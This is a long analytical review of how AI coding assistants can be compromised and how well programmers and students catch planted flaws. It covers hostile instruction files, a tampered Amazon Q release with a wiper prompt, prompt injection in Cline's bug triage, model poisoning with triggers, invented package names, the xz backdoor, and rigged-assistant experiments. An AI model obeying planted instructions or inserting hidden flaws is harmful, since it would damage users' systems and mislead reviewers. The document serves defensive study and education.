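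That repair depends on the person's answer. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports a weakness in Q's supporting software that let a malicious project run commands when a user opened it. The software asked whether the user trusted the project, and the attack worked only if the user said yes. A student who has just downloaded a project to work on it will probably say yes.

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported an attack of this kind on a real user. Many coding agents follow an instruction file if they find one in the folder where they start. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an agent on a customer's computer that started in the downloads folder, found such a file and tried to install malicious software, which the company stopped. Nobody knows how the file got there, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner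 kapert Agenten* (2026), a German account that also points out the company's commercial interest in the story.

### Tampered tools and updates

An attacker can also compromise an assistant by altering the program around the model. In July 2025, someone got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q extension for Visual Studio Code, an official release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access credential with too many permissions, which let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository. A syntax error stopped the code from running. It was reportedly a prompt meant to make the assistant destroy data, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), which puts installations across all versions at more than 964,000.

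A case from February 2026 combined hostile text with a tampered release. Cline, an open-source coding agent, used an AI system to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that a hostile report could make this system run commands, and that the weakness exposed the credentials for publishing new versions. A security researcher reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline acted only when the researcher made it public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong credential. Eight days later an outsider used the exposed credential to publish an altered version, which stayed available for about eight hours. Its only effect was to install another, legitimate program that users hadn't asked for.

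On 29 October 2026, the company that makes the Cursor code editor found a modified copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its own marketplace for extensions. Cursor's *Security notice* estimates that the copy affected at most 5,000 users in the eleven hours it was available. The copy sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote access. The remote access setup would have failed on nearly every machine, partly because of errors in the malicious code. The attacker's mistakes also prevented much of the harm from Amazon's extension.

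These attackers targeted programmers' computers and data. None of the incidents involved an assistant that wrote flaws into its user's program, but an earlier case shows that an altered programming tool can do that. Cox recounts in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that in 2015 researchers discovered a modified copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added malicious code to every iPhone app that developers built with it. The code got into at least two widely used apps.

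### The author's intentions and mistakes

Code reviewers generally assume that the author means no harm. A reviewer who sees `find_user` pasting a name into a query puts in a placeholder, perhaps mentions it to the author, and reads on. If an attacker has compromised the assistant, this repair leaves the cause in place, and the planted flaw is a reason to stop using the tool and reread everything it has written. But the reviewer can't tell from the code which response is right, because the line looks the same whether it comes from bad examples in the training data or from an attacker.

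Common forms of security training prepare students unevenly for code written by a hostile author. In a secure-coding course, the attacker is an outsider who enters malicious input into the finished program, and the programmer who left the flaw was careless. CTF designers plant flaws on purpose, but they want players to find them. Phishing exercises come closer, since they teach people that routine-looking messages can come from an attacker and train them to report suspicious ones. A student who reported an odd suggestion could protect everyone else who uses the same assistant, as early reports helped the company in Lain and colleagues' phishing trial.

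Reviewers also expect errors to look like the mistakes that programmers usually make. This is a fair guide to an ordinary assistant, but it affects where reviewers look. Someone who knows that current models avoid SQL injection in most of Veracode's tasks may reasonably skim the queries and concentrate on log files. Those pass rates measure how often models avoid accidental flaws, and they don't show where an attacker would want to place one.

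Still, a planted flaw can be ordinary. Roesner and Kohno got agents, with varying success, to write known insecure patterns, such as skipping the check of a website's identity or accepting a login token without verifying its signature. A more openly malicious flaw, in which a function gave out private data when it received a keyword, carried over much less well. Students who had learned the insecure patterns in a course could recognise them in the assistant's code, but they might not realise that someone had planted them, because programmers sometimes skip the website check for legitimate reasons, such as connecting to a company's internal server.

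### A good record

After reading 100 clean functions by the same author, most reviewers read the next one less closely. This is reasonable if the author's mistakes occur at random. An author who gets a share *p* of functions wrong writes 100 clean ones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^100, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. A reviewer who has seen 100 clean functions can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of this author's functions contain a flaw.

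The calculation assumes that the next function is written under the same conditions as the first hundred, and a poisoned model violates that assumption. Souly and colleagues' models behaved normally without the trigger, and phrases that merely resembled it usually had no effect. A student could check any number of answers without the trigger and learn nothing about what the model does when the trigger appears. Hostile instructions and tampered updates cause the same problem. A hostile file or a bad update can compromise an assistant that was sound the day before, without changing its name or chat window.

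An attacker can also build a good record in order to misuse it. The best-known case involves xz, free compression software included in many Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted a harmless first change in October 2021 and kept contributing for more than two years. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the unpaid maintainer was too slow, and the maintainer gradually shared control of the project. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. The backdoor reached pre-release versions of several Linux systems.

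Many of the early contributions look sound even in hindsight. A careful reviewer would have been right to approve them, and would have learned nothing from them about the harmful change that came later.

### Comments, tests and answers

A reviewer who doubts a line of code looks for other evidence, such as a comment that explains it, a passing test or a summary of the change. Even when a colleague wrote all of these, a mismatch between the explanation and the code can expose an honest mistake. But they don't protect against a hostile author. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberDual* that an attacker who writes a change also controls its comments and the message that describes it. If a compromised assistant adds the comment "input already checked" above an insecure query, the reviewer has no more reason to trust the comment than the query.

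Jia Tan misled people with both tests and explanations. The backdoor's code was in test data files, which other developers had no reason to read because a note in the project had long explained that such files had no readable source. When the backdoor caused error messages on some systems, Jia Tan published a supposed fix unrelated to the real cause. The next day, Jia Tan replaced the test files, saying the new versions would be easier to reproduce.

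Tests are better evidence if students know what the tests check. An assistant's test for `find_user` would probably search only for "alice". When an agent reports that all tests passed, students have even less evidence, because they haven't seen the tests run. Students can get evidence that the assistant didn't shape by writing their own test, such as a search for `O'Brien`.

When someone doubts a colleague's code, asking the colleague usually settles the matter. A colleague asked to explain a missing check may realise it was a mistake, and one who lies risks being caught later. One engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study got a useful answer by asking Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Asking a compromised assistant the same question could do harm, because a reassuring answer ends the review. The xz project shows how convincing such answers can be. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma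 leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), the first public report of the attack, cites Jia Tan's messages about the "fixes" as a reason to suspect direct involvement. Before the discovery, those messages had looked like ordinary maintenance.

The attacker could not explain away all of the backdoor's side effects. Freund, a database developer, noticed that logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund was not a security researcher, but he investigated these problems and found the backdoor. Students can learn to investigate unexplained behavior in the same way, including when a program crashes on an apostrophe.

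### Commands and packages

Code review covers the lines that an author added or removed, but much of what an agent does, such as running commands and installing software, doesn't change the project's files. The altered release of Cline did nothing to its users' code, and the modified copy of Claude Code worked in the background, so a student who audited every line of a project on those days would have found no sign of either.

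Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that anyone can publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Some packages run code as soon as someone installs them, which is how the altered Cline release installed its extra program. When a change adds a harmful package, the reviewer may see only one new line with its name, because the harmful code is stored elsewhere.

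Even without tampering, assistants also name packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The 2024 study that Churilov repeated found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The one open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial models, but the best models have hardly improved since 2024.

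An attacker can register an invented name, put malicious code in the package and wait for an assistant to recommend it. All five models invented 104 names in common, so one registration could reach users of several assistants. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Only about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, although at least 23 names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) demonstrates a more direct attack, in which add-on instructions that an agent trusts can make it recommend a package name the attacker chose. It also notes that developers struggle to spot invented names because they sound plausible.

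Trying to install a package is a misleading way to check it. If the assistant invented the name, the installation fails harmlessly when nobody has registered it but succeeds when an attacker has, and a student may well take that success as proof that the package is genuine. Students would do better to look up who publishes the package, how long it has existed and which established projects use it. Cox advises doing without a package wherever possible. But distrusting every unfamiliar name would produce false alarms, because a Python program sometimes refers to a package by a name that differs from its registry name. Churilov had to remove 26 correct names from an earlier list of invented ones for this reason.

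Students who read `find_user` in a lab don't practice deciding whether an agent should run a command. That decision is more like judging whether an email is phishing, because it interrupts other work and the request usually looks routine. If the comparison holds, short training may help as little as it did in Ho and colleagues' hospital trial. Limiting what the agent can do without permission would protect students whether or not they are paying attention.

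### A separate checker

Reviewers also rely on outside checks, such as a scanner or a second reader who had no part in writing the code. If a single product writes the code, scans it and summarises the results, the student has no independent check. The value of a second opinion depends on how the attacker compromised the assistant. This table shows that value for each kind of attack, inferred from how the attack works.

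| What the attacker altered | New chat with the same assistant | Another company's assistant, reading the same project | Scanner that the student starts separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Same model, so it may hide the same flaw | Separate, unless the planted text was in its training data too | Separate |
| Text in the project | Reads the same hostile text | Reads the same text but may not obey it | Doesn't follow instructions in the text |
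| The tool or an update | Runs through the same altered tool | Separate if it runs on another computer | Separate if it runs on another computer |

The last row includes another computer because an altered tool may have changed other software on the student's machine. The scanner in the right-hand column remains mostly useful in every row, although it still doesn't detect flaws such as missing authorization.

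AI agents used in place of human reviewers catch most planted flaws, but not all. In a study by Yang and colleagues, three agents caught 85% to 91% of the 1,088 flaws that other AI agents had hidden in open-source code. When a reviewer based on Claude missed a flaw, a reviewer from a second company caught it about two-thirds of the time. Reviewers from different companies therefore miss some of the same flaws, but a second one is still well worth having.

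### An old warning

Security specialists could object that they never trusted authors, and a long record supports them. Cox traces the concern to a 1974 US Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system, which examined how someone might hide a "trap door" in the system. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how to hide one where no reader of the source code would find it. Thompson had altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, so that its translation of the Unix login program also accepted a password Thompson had chosen. The altered compiler also put the changes back whenever it translated a new version of itself, so they would persist even after Thompson deleted them from the source code. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

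Teachers also have long-established principles for limiting the damage that bad code can do. Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024), in *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, argue that design principles from 1975 still apply to AI-written code. One of them, least privilege, holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. After its February incident, Cline followed this principle by deciding that future automation would have read-only access and no ability to run commands.

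However, everyday programming has never assumed that authors are hostile. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes the willingness to give responsibility to strangers as one of the strengths of open-source development, but concludes that a patient attacker would have a good chance of reaching a position of trust in many important projects. Jia Tan reached such a position about 38 years after Thompson's lecture. Programming students get even less practice in distrusting authors, since their exercises mostly teach them to distrust input. The objection is right about security theory, but it doesn't show that students have learned to review code from an author who may be working against them.

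Assistants also create a new difficulty because they may act on the comments in a program, which Thompson's compiler ignored. A bug report or a page of documentation can now affect the code an assistant writes, so a reviewer has to consider files that contain no code.

Comparing a suspicious tool with a clean one has also become harder. Cox recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result is identical to the published version. Cline used a similar method after its incident, comparing its earlier releases file by file with the source. A language model has no readable source to compare it with, and the same request may produce different code each time. Thompson's altered compiler worked every time, while Roesner and Kohno's attack depended on the model and on the agent built around it. That makes such an attack less reliable,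 but it also means that getting sound code on a second try doesn't show that a flaw in the first was an accident.

Jia Tan contributed to xz for more than a year before gaining permission to change the project directly, but students often let an assistant edit their files on the first day they use it, and may let it run commands as well. Having read Thompson might not make them more careful. Experiments with rigged assistants come closest to measuring what people do in practice.

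## Experiments on professionals with a rigged assistant

When someone using an ordinary assistant writes a secure program, the user may have been careful or the assistant's suggestion may have been good. Researchers can remove most of that doubt by rigging an assistant to suggest insecure code, because they choose the flaw and can see whether it ends up in the user's program. Two experiments have done this with working programmers. Neither asked participants to audit code or, unlike classroom trials with students, taught them anything beforehand. Both measured what programmers did with a planted flaw while working on another task.

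### Thirty developers and four planted flaws

Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 developers from three companies for *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. The smallest company had 60 employees and the largest had more than 30,000. The developers averaged ten years of programming experience, and 12 of them worked mainly in cybersecurity. The researchers divided the developers into three groups of ten, each with four of the security specialists.

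One group had a code generator that, like ChatGPT, returned a whole snippet in answer to a request in English. A second had a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code as the developer typed. A third had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a model that the researchers had poisoned so that it suggested insecure code for the study's tasks. The researchers hid this from the participants and asked them to imagine they were building a real application.

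The application had to encrypt users' social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's internet address by running a system command. For encryption, the model suggested ECB mode and a hard-coded key that looked like a random string. It also suggested a database query open to SQL injection and a system command run with `shell=True`, the setting that allows command injection. The table shows how many developers submitted each flaw and how many of them had taken it from the tool.

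| Flaw | No tool | Rigged completion tool | Rigged generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8 of 10 (80%), 4 from the tool | 10 of 10 (100%), 9 from the tool |
| ECB mode | 1 of 9 (11%) | 3 of 10 (30%), all from the tool | 8 of 10 (80%), all from the tool |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%), 3 from the tool | 9 of 10 (90%), all from the tool |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 10 (50%), 3 from the tool | 7 of 10 (70%), all from the tool |

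One developer without a tool failed to finish the encryption task. All the other programs worked, so a functional test would have missed every flaw in the table.

Depending on the flaw, 70% to 100% of developers with the generator left it in their programs, compared with 11% to 90% of those without a tool. The 90% was for SQL injection, one of the most widely taught flaws. The one developer without a tool who avoided it said they did so by accident, while changing the code several times to get rid of errors. All nine generator users with an injectable query had taken it from the tool, but most of them would probably have written one anyway, so the tool's influence shows in the other three rows.

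The size of that influence is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Oh and colleagues report a significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005), but their test treats the 118 results as independent when nearly every developer contributed four of them. When each vulnerability is tested separately, the gap for ECB is still very unlikely to be chance. For command injection, a gap as large as the one observed, seven of ten against two of ten, would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool made no difference.

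The design also lacked a group with a clean version of the generator, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of having a generator at all. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, users of an ordinary assistant from about the same period also wrote weaker encryption than people without one, so some of the damage might have happened with a clean generator.

### Why the completion tool did less harm

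Developers using the completion tool took 13 of 40 possible planted flaws from it, while those using the generator took 33 of 40. Both tools used the same model, but their users got their first drafts from different sources.

A completion tool is little help with an empty function, so most people in the completion group began by searching the web. Five pasted in code they found there, which didn't trigger any suggestions. Another three read an example and typed it out. These three already knew what they wanted to write and often ignored the tool. Generator users mostly skipped the web search and started from the tool's snippet.

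Web searches worked fairly well for the developers on encryption. Four people in the group without a tool found the same page, whose example used a random key and the safe EAX mode, which the encryption library's official documentation also recommended. For the command task, eight of the ten left out `shell=True` without thinking about it and so got Python's safe default. Much of the security came from good examples and good defaults, and developers who start from a rigged generator may never see either.

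The completion tool could still do harm while developers were fixing errors. One specialist had chosen a sound encryption mode but, while fixing an unrelated error, accepted the tool's suggestion to use ECB. The same thing happened with a key-length error. "I just used the code that the tool suggested," the developer said afterwards. People reviewing AI-written code might benefit from rereading whatever changed during the last round of bug fixing.

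Before the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, about nine in ten of them students, and their answers about trust would have predicted the opposite result. Half (50.8%) said they trusted code from completion tools often or always, and only 12.2% said so of generators. The survey and the laboratory study involved different groups, but people who say they distrust a tool evidently don't always check its code.

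Today's coding agents resemble the generator far more than the completion tool, and students who use them have even less reason to read the documentation.

### Whether security specialists resisted

The 12 specialists are the group in this experiment closest to people with security training. Each developer could leave up to four flaws, and this table counts all the flaws they left, whether or not a tool introduced them.

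| Group | Security specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 9 of 16 | 7 of 22 |
| Rigged completion tool | 13 of 16 | 11 of 24 |
| Rigged generator | 12 of 16 | 22 of 24 |

Security specialists did somewhat better than the other developers with the generator, much worse with the completion tool, and worse with no tool. Each figure in the specialists' column comes from four people, so one person can shift it by up to 25 percentage points. That is far too few people to show that specialists are easier to fool. However, the eight specialists with a rigged tool left in 25 of a possible 32 flaws, which is enough to reject the idea that people who work in security reliably catch flaws of this kind. None of the eight used a secure encryption key.

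One likely reason is that "security" covers many kinds of work. When the researchers asked, most of the specialists already knew about SQL injection and the risks of encryption, but most were unfamiliar with how to use encryption safely in practice. The 18 developers in the comparison group mainly built tools for analysing compiled programs, which is closer to security work than ordinary programming is.

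Specialists also had knowledge they did not use. Some sensed that the study involved security, which in effect cued them to think about it, yet most said they had concentrated on getting the code to work. Similarly, Bappy and colleagues observed that engineers who had just discussed security risks left them out of their first prompts.

Among the participants who resisted the assistant's insecure code, the success of a repair depended heavily on its details. One specialist with one year of programming experience replaced the injectable query with a safe one and repeatedly asked the generator for more secure code. The same person also tried to build a random key from the current time, but ran into errors and used the tool's fixed key when time ran short.

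For the command task, the same developer kept `shell=True` and added a filter that rejected website names containing certain special characters. Oh and colleagues scored the function as secure. But the filter they print checks for only two characters, and neither is the semicolon that caused the problem in `line_count`. If that is the whole filter, eight of the ten generator users left a command injection vulnerability in their code, and the researchers' review missed one.

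Another developer, who worked outside security, switched from ECB to a safer mode but kept the fixed key from the same task, even though the two flaws were close together.

Studies of ordinary assistants also found little advantage for security specialists. Jost and colleagues found no benefit from a security background among the developers in their Gemini experiment. *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026) reports that 87.5% of participants with high cybersecurity expertise and 90% of those with less asked ChatGPT to write the code for a particular protection. The experts more often asked it whether their code was secure, but that check doesn't help if the assistant is compromised.

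Security experience may even make people trust AI-written code more. In Oh and colleagues' survey, respondents who reported such experience were significantly more willing to trust it than those who reported none. The researchers suggest that the experienced respondents felt able to catch and fix any problem. If so, many were overconfident, because self-reported experience correlated only weakly (0.18) with the ability to find flaws in a short quiz.

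### Checking that the code works

Generator users typically typed a short request such as "Generate AES encryption", skimmed the answer, and ran it. Four of the ten weren't confident that they understood the code, but they pasted it in and submitted it once they saw that the output met the requirements. Lack of time was part of the reason. The specialist who had accepted ECB during bug fixing said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

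Even the most suspicious generator user, also a specialist, worried about whether the code would work rather than its security. This developer rejected the tool's code for two of the three tasks because it might not run properly, and said that with a tool that definitely worked, "I'd be totally okay with using the suggested code". Rejecting the code kept out three of the four planted flaws, though the developer then wrote a fixed key by hand. This protection will probably fade as assistants improve, because programmers who check only whether code runs will find fewer reasons to reject it.

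Developers also left vulnerabilities in tasks they found easy or familiar. All the generator users rated the command task as very easy, but at least seven of them submitted code vulnerable to command injection. Across the three groups, developers were most confident that they understood their code in the database task, because most of them worked with SQL regularly, but 26 of the 30 left an injection vulnerability in it.

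The survey suggests that this way of judging code is normal. Respondents mostly explained their trust or distrust by whether the suggestions worked, and only three of the 238 gave security as a reason for distrust.

The survey also included a small audit in which respondents had to identify the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code, one with a mistake in handling an encryption key and one with a mistake in AES encryption. Of the respondents, 41.2% found the key-handling mistake and 18.5% found the AES mistake. Only 8.4% found both, although 68.5% had taken a computer security course as undergraduates.

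This quiz is the part of the paper closest to a student auditor's situation. Most respondents were students, most had been taught some security, and they knew from the question that there was a flaw. The quiz covers only cryptography, and people may not try very hard on an online survey. Still, it suggests that many students who have taken a security course couldn't have rejected the encryption code in the laboratory study even if they had been told to check it.

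Oh and colleagues later emailed respondents to ask whether they knew about poisoning attacks on coding assistants, and had them explain the idea so that they couldn't just answer yes. Of those who replied, 91.9% said they were unfamiliar with it. The paper doesn't give the number of replies, though a different follow-up email drew 59. The question dates from 2023, before the incidents with Amazon Q and Cline, so awareness has probably grown. Knowing about poisoning wouldn't help anyone recognise ECB, but it might change what they do after finding it, since a person who has never heard of a poisoned model will fix the line and keep using the tool.

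### A warning about MD5

Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested three on-screen measures that could prompt programmers to check code they wouldn't check on their own. The measures were prompts to think about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published password guidelines from OWASP and NIST. The participants were 76 freelance developers, who had to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, they worked with an imitation of ChatGPT that suggested MD5, a fast hash that makes stolen passwords easy to guess.

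All three made participants more aware of security. But 32% of the developers the researchers notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak suggestion. They believed it was secure, and were often confident about it.

In other experiments, plain requests have worked better than written guidance. Yardim and colleagues found that asking freelancers for secure storage sharply reduced the number of readable passwords. In the 2022 code reviews by Braz and colleagues, adding checklists to a security instruction had no measurable benefit.

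A warning evidently doesn't always correct a mistaken belief that the suggested code is safe. A secure-coding course could help, because a student who has seen how fast a thief can test guesses against MD5 has a reason to believe the warning.

The share who accepted weak code despite the warning is uncertain. If the 76 developers were split evenly across four conditions and only one carried the warning, 32% would be six people out of 19, which is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 57%.

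The researchers could issue a warning because they knew the suggestion was bad. In practice, a warning about a compromised assistant's suggestions would have to come from a separate checker, such as a scanner that recognises MD5.

### Common flaws and hidden flaws

Oh and colleagues' model had about six billion parameters and was much weaker than the assistants programmers use now. The tasks were short and unrelated to the developers' jobs, the pay was $12, and the researchers concede that participants may have cared less about quality than they would at work. It is hard to guess how a better model would change the results. Its explanations would be more persuasive, but programmers have also heard much more about AI mistakes since 2023.

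The rigged tools also offered insecure code for every task in the study. A real attacker would more likely want a model that does so rarely, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. In this respect, a real reviewer would probably do worse than these developers did.

The bigger gap is that neither experiment used a well-hidden flaw, which could get past a reader who checks the code and knows all the usual patterns. Secure-coding courses already teach all the flaws that were used, and only the fixed key that looked random was disguised at all. Someone who accepts ECB either didn't look or didn't know the pattern.

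The acceptance rates are probably a minimum for subtler flaws, because someone who misses ECB is unlikely to catch them. Reviewers in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues were likewise much worse at spotting the unchecked number than the more familiar SQL injection.

The differences between groups are a less reliable guide. Developers without a tool chose safer encryption largely because web pages and documentation recommended it, but no documentation will point out that a particular function fails to check who is making a request. The specialists' poor results might not carry over either. They struggled with the practical use of encryption, and someone whose job is to hunt for malicious behaviour could be better at noticing deliberate concealment than at choosing an encryption mode. The study had four specialists in each group and no concealed flaws, so Oh and colleagues couldn't test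 that.

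## Classroom studies of students given insecure AI code

A few studies have used insecure AI code in teaching, and they come closest to testing whether security training prepares students to audit it. In one, students worked with a rigged assistant on tasks that never mentioned security. In another, students had to find flaws in code written by people and models. The rest tried out new exercises and mostly asked participants for their opinions of the exercises.

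### Sixty-one students and a rigged assistant

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Students in Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code*, describe Bifröst, a teaching system they tried in an undergraduate security class. They first surveyed 68 students and left out seven who had never used an AI tool for programming. Of the remaining 61 students, 51 had completed a university security course, nine were taking one, and one had studied security only at high school. All 61 had programmed for at least two years.

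In the survey, 31 students distrusted the security of AI-written code, 19 were neutral and 11 trusted it. Most of the neutral students had no clear opinion, either because they hadn't paid attention to security in their assignments or because they had no experience with it. Two of the students who trusted the code explained that it worked, but code can work and still be insecure, as `find_user` is.

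Each student then received two Python tasks and an extension for Visual Studio Code, the editor that nearly all of them already used. The first task was to write functions that encrypt and decrypt text with AES, and the second was to write a function that runs Linux commands. Students described in English the code they wanted, and the extension suggested code that they could insert into their file by pressing a "Use code" button. The instructor didn't tell them that the researchers had poisoned the model behind the extension. The model suggested ECB mode for the first task and `shell=True` for the second, two of the flaws that Oh and colleagues had planted in their experiment with professionals.

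The researchers' server recorded the suggestions and which ones the students chose to use. After the students submitted their programs, the researchers ran two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Bandit, on the code. They then emailed each student a report that marked the vulnerable lines, explained the cause and revealed the deception. The report also linked to a second survey.

Almost everyone submitted the insecure code:

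| Students who submitted the planted flaw | AES encryption | Running commands |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted the security of AI code beforehand | 28 of 31 (90%) | 30 of 31 (97%) |
| Were neutral or trusted it | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| All students | 58 of 61 (95%) | 60 of 61 (98%) |

Only one of the 61 students avoided both flaws. The assistant suggested ECB to this student, who submitted code that used CBC, a safer mode, and deleted `shell=True` from the suggestion on the second task. Two others avoided ECB by naming a safer mode in their request, but both later submitted `shell=True`. The first student was therefore the only one who caught a flaw by checking the assistant's code.

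The results are so lopsided that the size of the class matters little. If the 61 students were a random sample of similar students, the true share submitting the first flaw would lie between about 86% and 99%. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar outcome. Its 21 participants were mostly graduate students with security training, and 17 of them submitted both of the flaws that a tampered assistant had planted.

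### What the submissions leave open

A student may submit code that uses ECB because they didn't read it, didn't notice the mode, or didn't know that the mode is unsafe. Bifröst counts all three as the same failure. Lack of knowledge probably contributed a lot to failures on the first task, since few respondents to Oh and colleagues' survey could find an AES mistake even when asked to. Park and colleagues could have learned more by telling students that their program contained a flaw and letting them look again, as Braz and colleagues did in their 2021 code review experiment.

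The students also had a slight cue to think about security, because they were in a security class and the first survey had asked them about the security of AI-written code. Students in a programming course unrelated to security would probably have done no better.

Park and colleagues treat distrust as an important first step towards resisting insecure suggestions, because all three students who avoided a flaw had said they distrusted AI code. But about half the class distrusted it, so three students picked at random would all have been distrusters about 12% of the time. All three had also taken a security course, but this is even weaker evidence, because most of the class had taken one and three students picked at random would all have done so 58% of the time. The study is therefore strong evidence that distrust and coursework weren't enough, and very weak evidence that either one helped.

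It also had no group with an untampered assistant, so it can't show how many of these flaws the poisoning caused. Few of the professionals who worked without a tool in Oh and colleagues' experiment used ECB or left a command injection flaw, which suggests that students would have made these mistakes less often on their own. It is less clear how they would have done with an ordinary assistant. In 2022, Perry and colleagues found that people using an untampered assistant also often submitted weak encryption, but assistants released since then pass most of Veracode's cryptography tasks. The poisoned model was also small and old by current standards, with about six billion parameters, and students may have expected less of it than of the assistants they normally use.

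The result for the second task needs more caution than the first. A student could have kept `shell=True` because a function written to run Linux commands might only ever receive them from its owner. A scanner that looks for the setting would still have reported it. No similar reason would justify using ECB in a general function for encrypting text.

### What the report changed

Only 21 of the 61 students (34%) answered the second survey, which repeated the question about trust in the security of AI-written code. Among these 21, the number who distrusted it rose from 10 (48%) to 15 (71%), while those who were neutral fell from seven to four and those who trusted it fell from four to two. Six students switched to distrust and one switched away from it.

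Park and colleagues report that this shift is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but they used a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.066, just above the customary 0.05 threshold. The test also can't correct for who answered. The survey link was inside the report, so the 21 respondents had opened it and were interested enough to reply. The 40 students who didn't answer may have changed their minds less.

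The study had no comparison group that received a lecture on insecure AI code, or nothing, between the two surveys. Students also answered the question soon after learning that an AI tool had fooled them as part of the course, so they could easily guess the answer the researchers hoped for.

The most serious problem is that the survey measured distrust of AI-written code, which had rarely kept students from submitting insecure code. Of the 31 students who distrusted AI-written code before the tasks, 28 submitted ECB anyway. There is no obvious reason to expect the five extra students who distrusted it to do better on a third task. Park and colleagues nevertheless conclude that experiences like Bifröst can develop students' critical evaluation skills. To test that, they needed to give students another programming task some weeks later, preferably with a different flaw, and compare their code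 with that of students who had not received the report.

Two students became more trusting. One, who had been neutral, wrote that "this is new to me and I am open to anything". The other moved from strong distrust to some trust and said they had seen no dangerous code from the poisoned model. Park and colleagues suspect that this student didn't read the report closely or didn't believe it. The student may instead have been the one who avoided both flaws, whose report would have had nothing to list. Either way, an emailed report was not enough for everyone, and Park and colleagues suggest adding a short class discussion.

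### Simulated phishing for programmers

Bifröst's teaching method resembles simulated phishing. Students encountered insecure code during an ordinary task, without warning, and then received an explanation of their own mistakes. This can show whether they look for flaws unprompted.

In an email test, usually only a minority of staff click and see the training page, whereas 60 of the 61 students using Bifröst had at least one flaw of their own to read about. Bifröst's material was also better suited to learning, because a student could compare the marked line with a safe version and see exactly what to change. The lesson from a fake email is vaguer, because the next one will look different.

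Security offices send test emails repeatedly, which is how Ho and colleagues could discover that their training had barely changed what hospital staff did, whereas Bifröst ran only once. Most phishing programmes also let staff report suspicious emails, and an exercise for programmers could likewise let students report suspicious suggestions. Park and colleagues scored only whether the submitted program contained the flaw, so a student who silently repaired it got the same result as one who would have warned the rest of the class.

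The rigged assistant also wrote insecure code on both tasks, so a student who rejected everything it wrote would have had a perfect score. Staff taking a phishing test still have to deal with their genuine email, so they can't simply delete every message. A longer version of Bifröst could use an assistant that writes mostly secure code and measure how much of the secure code students reject.

Deceiving students requires some justification, and phishing researchers have had to think about this for longer. *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a 2024 study of phishing training at a company, argued that advance notice would have spoiled the results because people change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. Employees did know in general that the company sent simulated phishing emails. When the study ended, the researchers emailed everyone a full explanation and gave them 60 days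 to withdraw. They never recorded what people typed into the fake websites.

Simulated phishing can do harm even with such precautions. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues collect harms reported in earlier research, including shame, distrust of the IT department, and staff clicking on purpose in protest. Tribune Publishing faced a public outcry when, after years of layoffs and pay cuts, it sent staff a test email promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000.

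Their own experiment asked 793 people to imagine reviewing a plan for a phishing test at their company. The researchers varied the details of the plan at random. People found it more acceptable if employees had consented in advance, and less acceptable if those who clicked would have to attend an interview or lose their job. The details had no measurable effect on whether people said they would click deliberately. These are opinions about an imaginary company, and students may feel differently about a teacher, but a teacher could apply the findings on consent and penalties by asking for consent at the start of the course and keeping the result out of the grade.

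Asking students for consent need not ruin the exercise. A teacher could announce in the first week that an assistant used in the course will at some point suggest insecure code, without saying when or in which task. The company's employees knew about phishing tests in much the same general way. After the announcement, more students might check the code than if nobody had warned them. But a warning in the first week is much weaker than one attached to a task, and teachers want students to stay careful after its effect fades.

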